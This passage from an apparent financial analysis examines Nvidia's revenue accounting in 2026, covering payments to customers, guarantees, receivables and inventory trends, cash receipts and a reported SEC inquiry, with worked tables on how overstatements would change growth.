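The rules are stricter about money that goes from the seller to the customer. Without them, a company could pay a customer $10 million, sell it an extra $10 million of goods and report higher sales, although no new money had come in. The seller has to subtract such a payment from revenue unless it receives something separate in return. If it pays more than the fair value of what it receives, it has to subtract the excess. The table shows what happens if Nvidia sells $100 million of racks and pays the buyer $10 million.

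| What Nvidia receives for its $10 million | Revenue it can record ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a rebate) | 90 |
| Cloud computing worth $10 million | 100 |
| Cloud computing worth $6 million | 96 |
| Shares worth $10 million | 100 |
| Shares worth $7 million | 97 |

The same treatment applies if Nvidia pays a company further down the chain, such as a neocloud that bought its racks from a server maker.

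If Nvidia buys the customer's shares at a fair price, it can therefore correctly record the full $100 million as revenue, even if the customer could not have afforded the racks without that cash. This means an auditor's approval of the revenue does not settle the argument about circular financing.

Fair value is also hard to establish for a private AI company, because its shares have no market price. The price Nvidia pays is good evidence of fair value if several other investors buy at the same price, but much weaker evidence if Nvidia is the main buyer.

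Guarantees raise a similar problem, because when one is included in a sale, part of the price may be payment for the guarantee. If a $100 million order includes a guarantee worth $3 million, for example, only $97 million is for hardware. The company giving the guarantee generally has to estimate its value and record that as a liability. Nvidia reported that the fair value of its $3.5 billion of lease guarantees was not significant. With a maximum of $118 billion, a small change in the estimated chance of default matters more, because each percentage point of expected loss is worth almost $1.2 billion.

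### Receivables and inventory as checks

When a company records sales too early, or sells to customers who can't pay, its unpaid customer bills, called receivables, usually grow faster than its revenue. Dividing receivables by a quarter's revenue and multiplying by 91 gives the number of days of sales that customers still owe. The same calculation with inventory and the cost of revenue gives the number of days of goods in stock. The October 2026 balances come from Lee's summary of Nvidia's release.

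| End of | Receivables ($ billion) | Days of sales | Inventory ($ billion) | Days of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 33.4 | 53 | 19.8 | 119 |
| January 2026 | 38.5 | 51 | 21.4 | 115 (estimated) |
| April 2026 | 40.7 | 45 | 25.8 | 115 |
| July 2026 | 63.1 | 60 | 31.6 | 119 |
| October 2026 | 81.0 | 64 | 39.7 | 124 |

Receivables rose 143% over the year, while revenue rose 103%. Lee describes a steady climb in the days of sales that customers owed, from 53 to 60 and then 64, but leaves out two quarters in which they owed fewer than before. The whole increase came after April 2026.

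If customers had still owed 53 days of sales in October 2026, receivables would have been about $68 billion. Slower collection therefore amounts to roughly $13 billion of extra credit, or $23 billion measured from April. Nvidia blames the timing of Rubin shipments and longer payment terms in large contracts with investment-grade customers.

Shipment timing alone can have a large effect. Suppose every customer pays after half a quarter. If sales are spread evenly, customers owe half of the quarter's revenue at the end, or about 45 days of sales. If 60% of sales fall in the second half, they owe about 55 days of sales, even though nobody is paying later. Vera Rubin was new, so heavy deliveries in September and October are plausible. If they are the main cause, the figure should fall again by January.

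Longer payment terms would be more worrying, because they can move sales from later quarters into earlier ones. A customer that would have waited until January for its own financing can instead accept racks in October and pay the following summer.

Nvidia's cash receipts are more reassuring, because invented sales would not produce this much cash. Revenue was $361.7 billion over the four quarters to October 2026, and receivables rose by $47.6 billion, so Nvidia must have collected about $314 billion, or 87% of its revenue. Cash from operations was $48.3 billion in the October quarter, twice as much as in either the July 2026 or the October 2025 quarter.

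Nvidia received $15.6 billion in advance payments from customers in the six months to July 2026, about twice as much as a year before. Buyers rarely pay before delivery unless they are worried they might not get the goods.

But cash receipts can't show whether demand is independent of Nvidia's funding. When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, it records the payment under investing activities. When the customer uses that money to buy Nvidia's racks, Nvidia records it as cash from operations. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia's share purchases equaled 57% of its cash from operations.

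Inventory shows little sign of weak demand. The increase to 124 days is small, and Nvidia was preparing for a much larger January quarter. Between January and July, raw materials tripled to $11.3 billion and half-finished products rose from $8.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion. If customers had been turning systems away, finished goods would probably have risen.

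### The SEC inquiry

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 17 November 2026, the day of Nvidia's results, that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company. The Journal described a civil inquiry, partly into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). Reuters reported three days later, citing two people briefed on the matter, that enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting problems.

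*The New York Times* confirmed the inquiry through its own sources, one of whom said it was at an early stage and might not lead to civil charges. None of the three could establish exactly which accounting issues the SEC is examining. An SEC spokesperson told Estrada that the agency does not comment on whether an investigation exists. No charges had followed by 5 December.

Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, the day of the Reuters report. The company had lost $2.6 trillion of market value in seven weeks, a decline that began well before anyone reported an inquiry. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. His departure did not affect sales in the October quarter, which had already closed.

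Press coverage has suggested possible subjects for the inquiry but hasn't shown that the SEC is pursuing any of them. One is Nvidia's decision in 2025 to report revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. The change removed Singapore, where the company in the export investigation, Megaspeed, is based, from Nvidia's list of locations. If the change misled investors, Nvidia could face penalties for poor disclosure, but its total revenue would be the same because each sale counts once, wherever the customer is.

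Other errors could affect the total. If Nvidia recorded October sales before customers had taken control of the goods, some revenue would move into the January quarter. If it paid more than fair value for customers' shares or computing, it would have to reduce its revenue. If it undervalued its guarantees, that would probably affect mainly its liabilities and profit. No public evidence shows that Nvidia made any of these mistakes.

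A small overstatement of revenue would be enough to make the claim that it doubled false, but only a large one would mean that revenue hadn't grown. This table shows how various overstatements of the October 2026 figure would affect the growth rate if the year-earlier figure is right.

| Overstatement | Corrected revenue ($ billion) | Year-on-year growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.8 | 103% |
| 1.6% | 114.0 | 100% |
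| 5% | 110.1 | 93% |
| 10% | 104.3 | 83% |

If Nvidia had overstated its revenue by $1.8 billion, revenue would not have doubled. Even a 10% overstatement, which would be a major scandal, would leave revenue growing faster than it did in the year to January 2026.

The material weaknesses Nvidia disclosed on 4 December are a stronger reason for caution than the SEC inquiry, at least until an outside accountant has reviewed the October 2026 figures for the delayed 10-Q.
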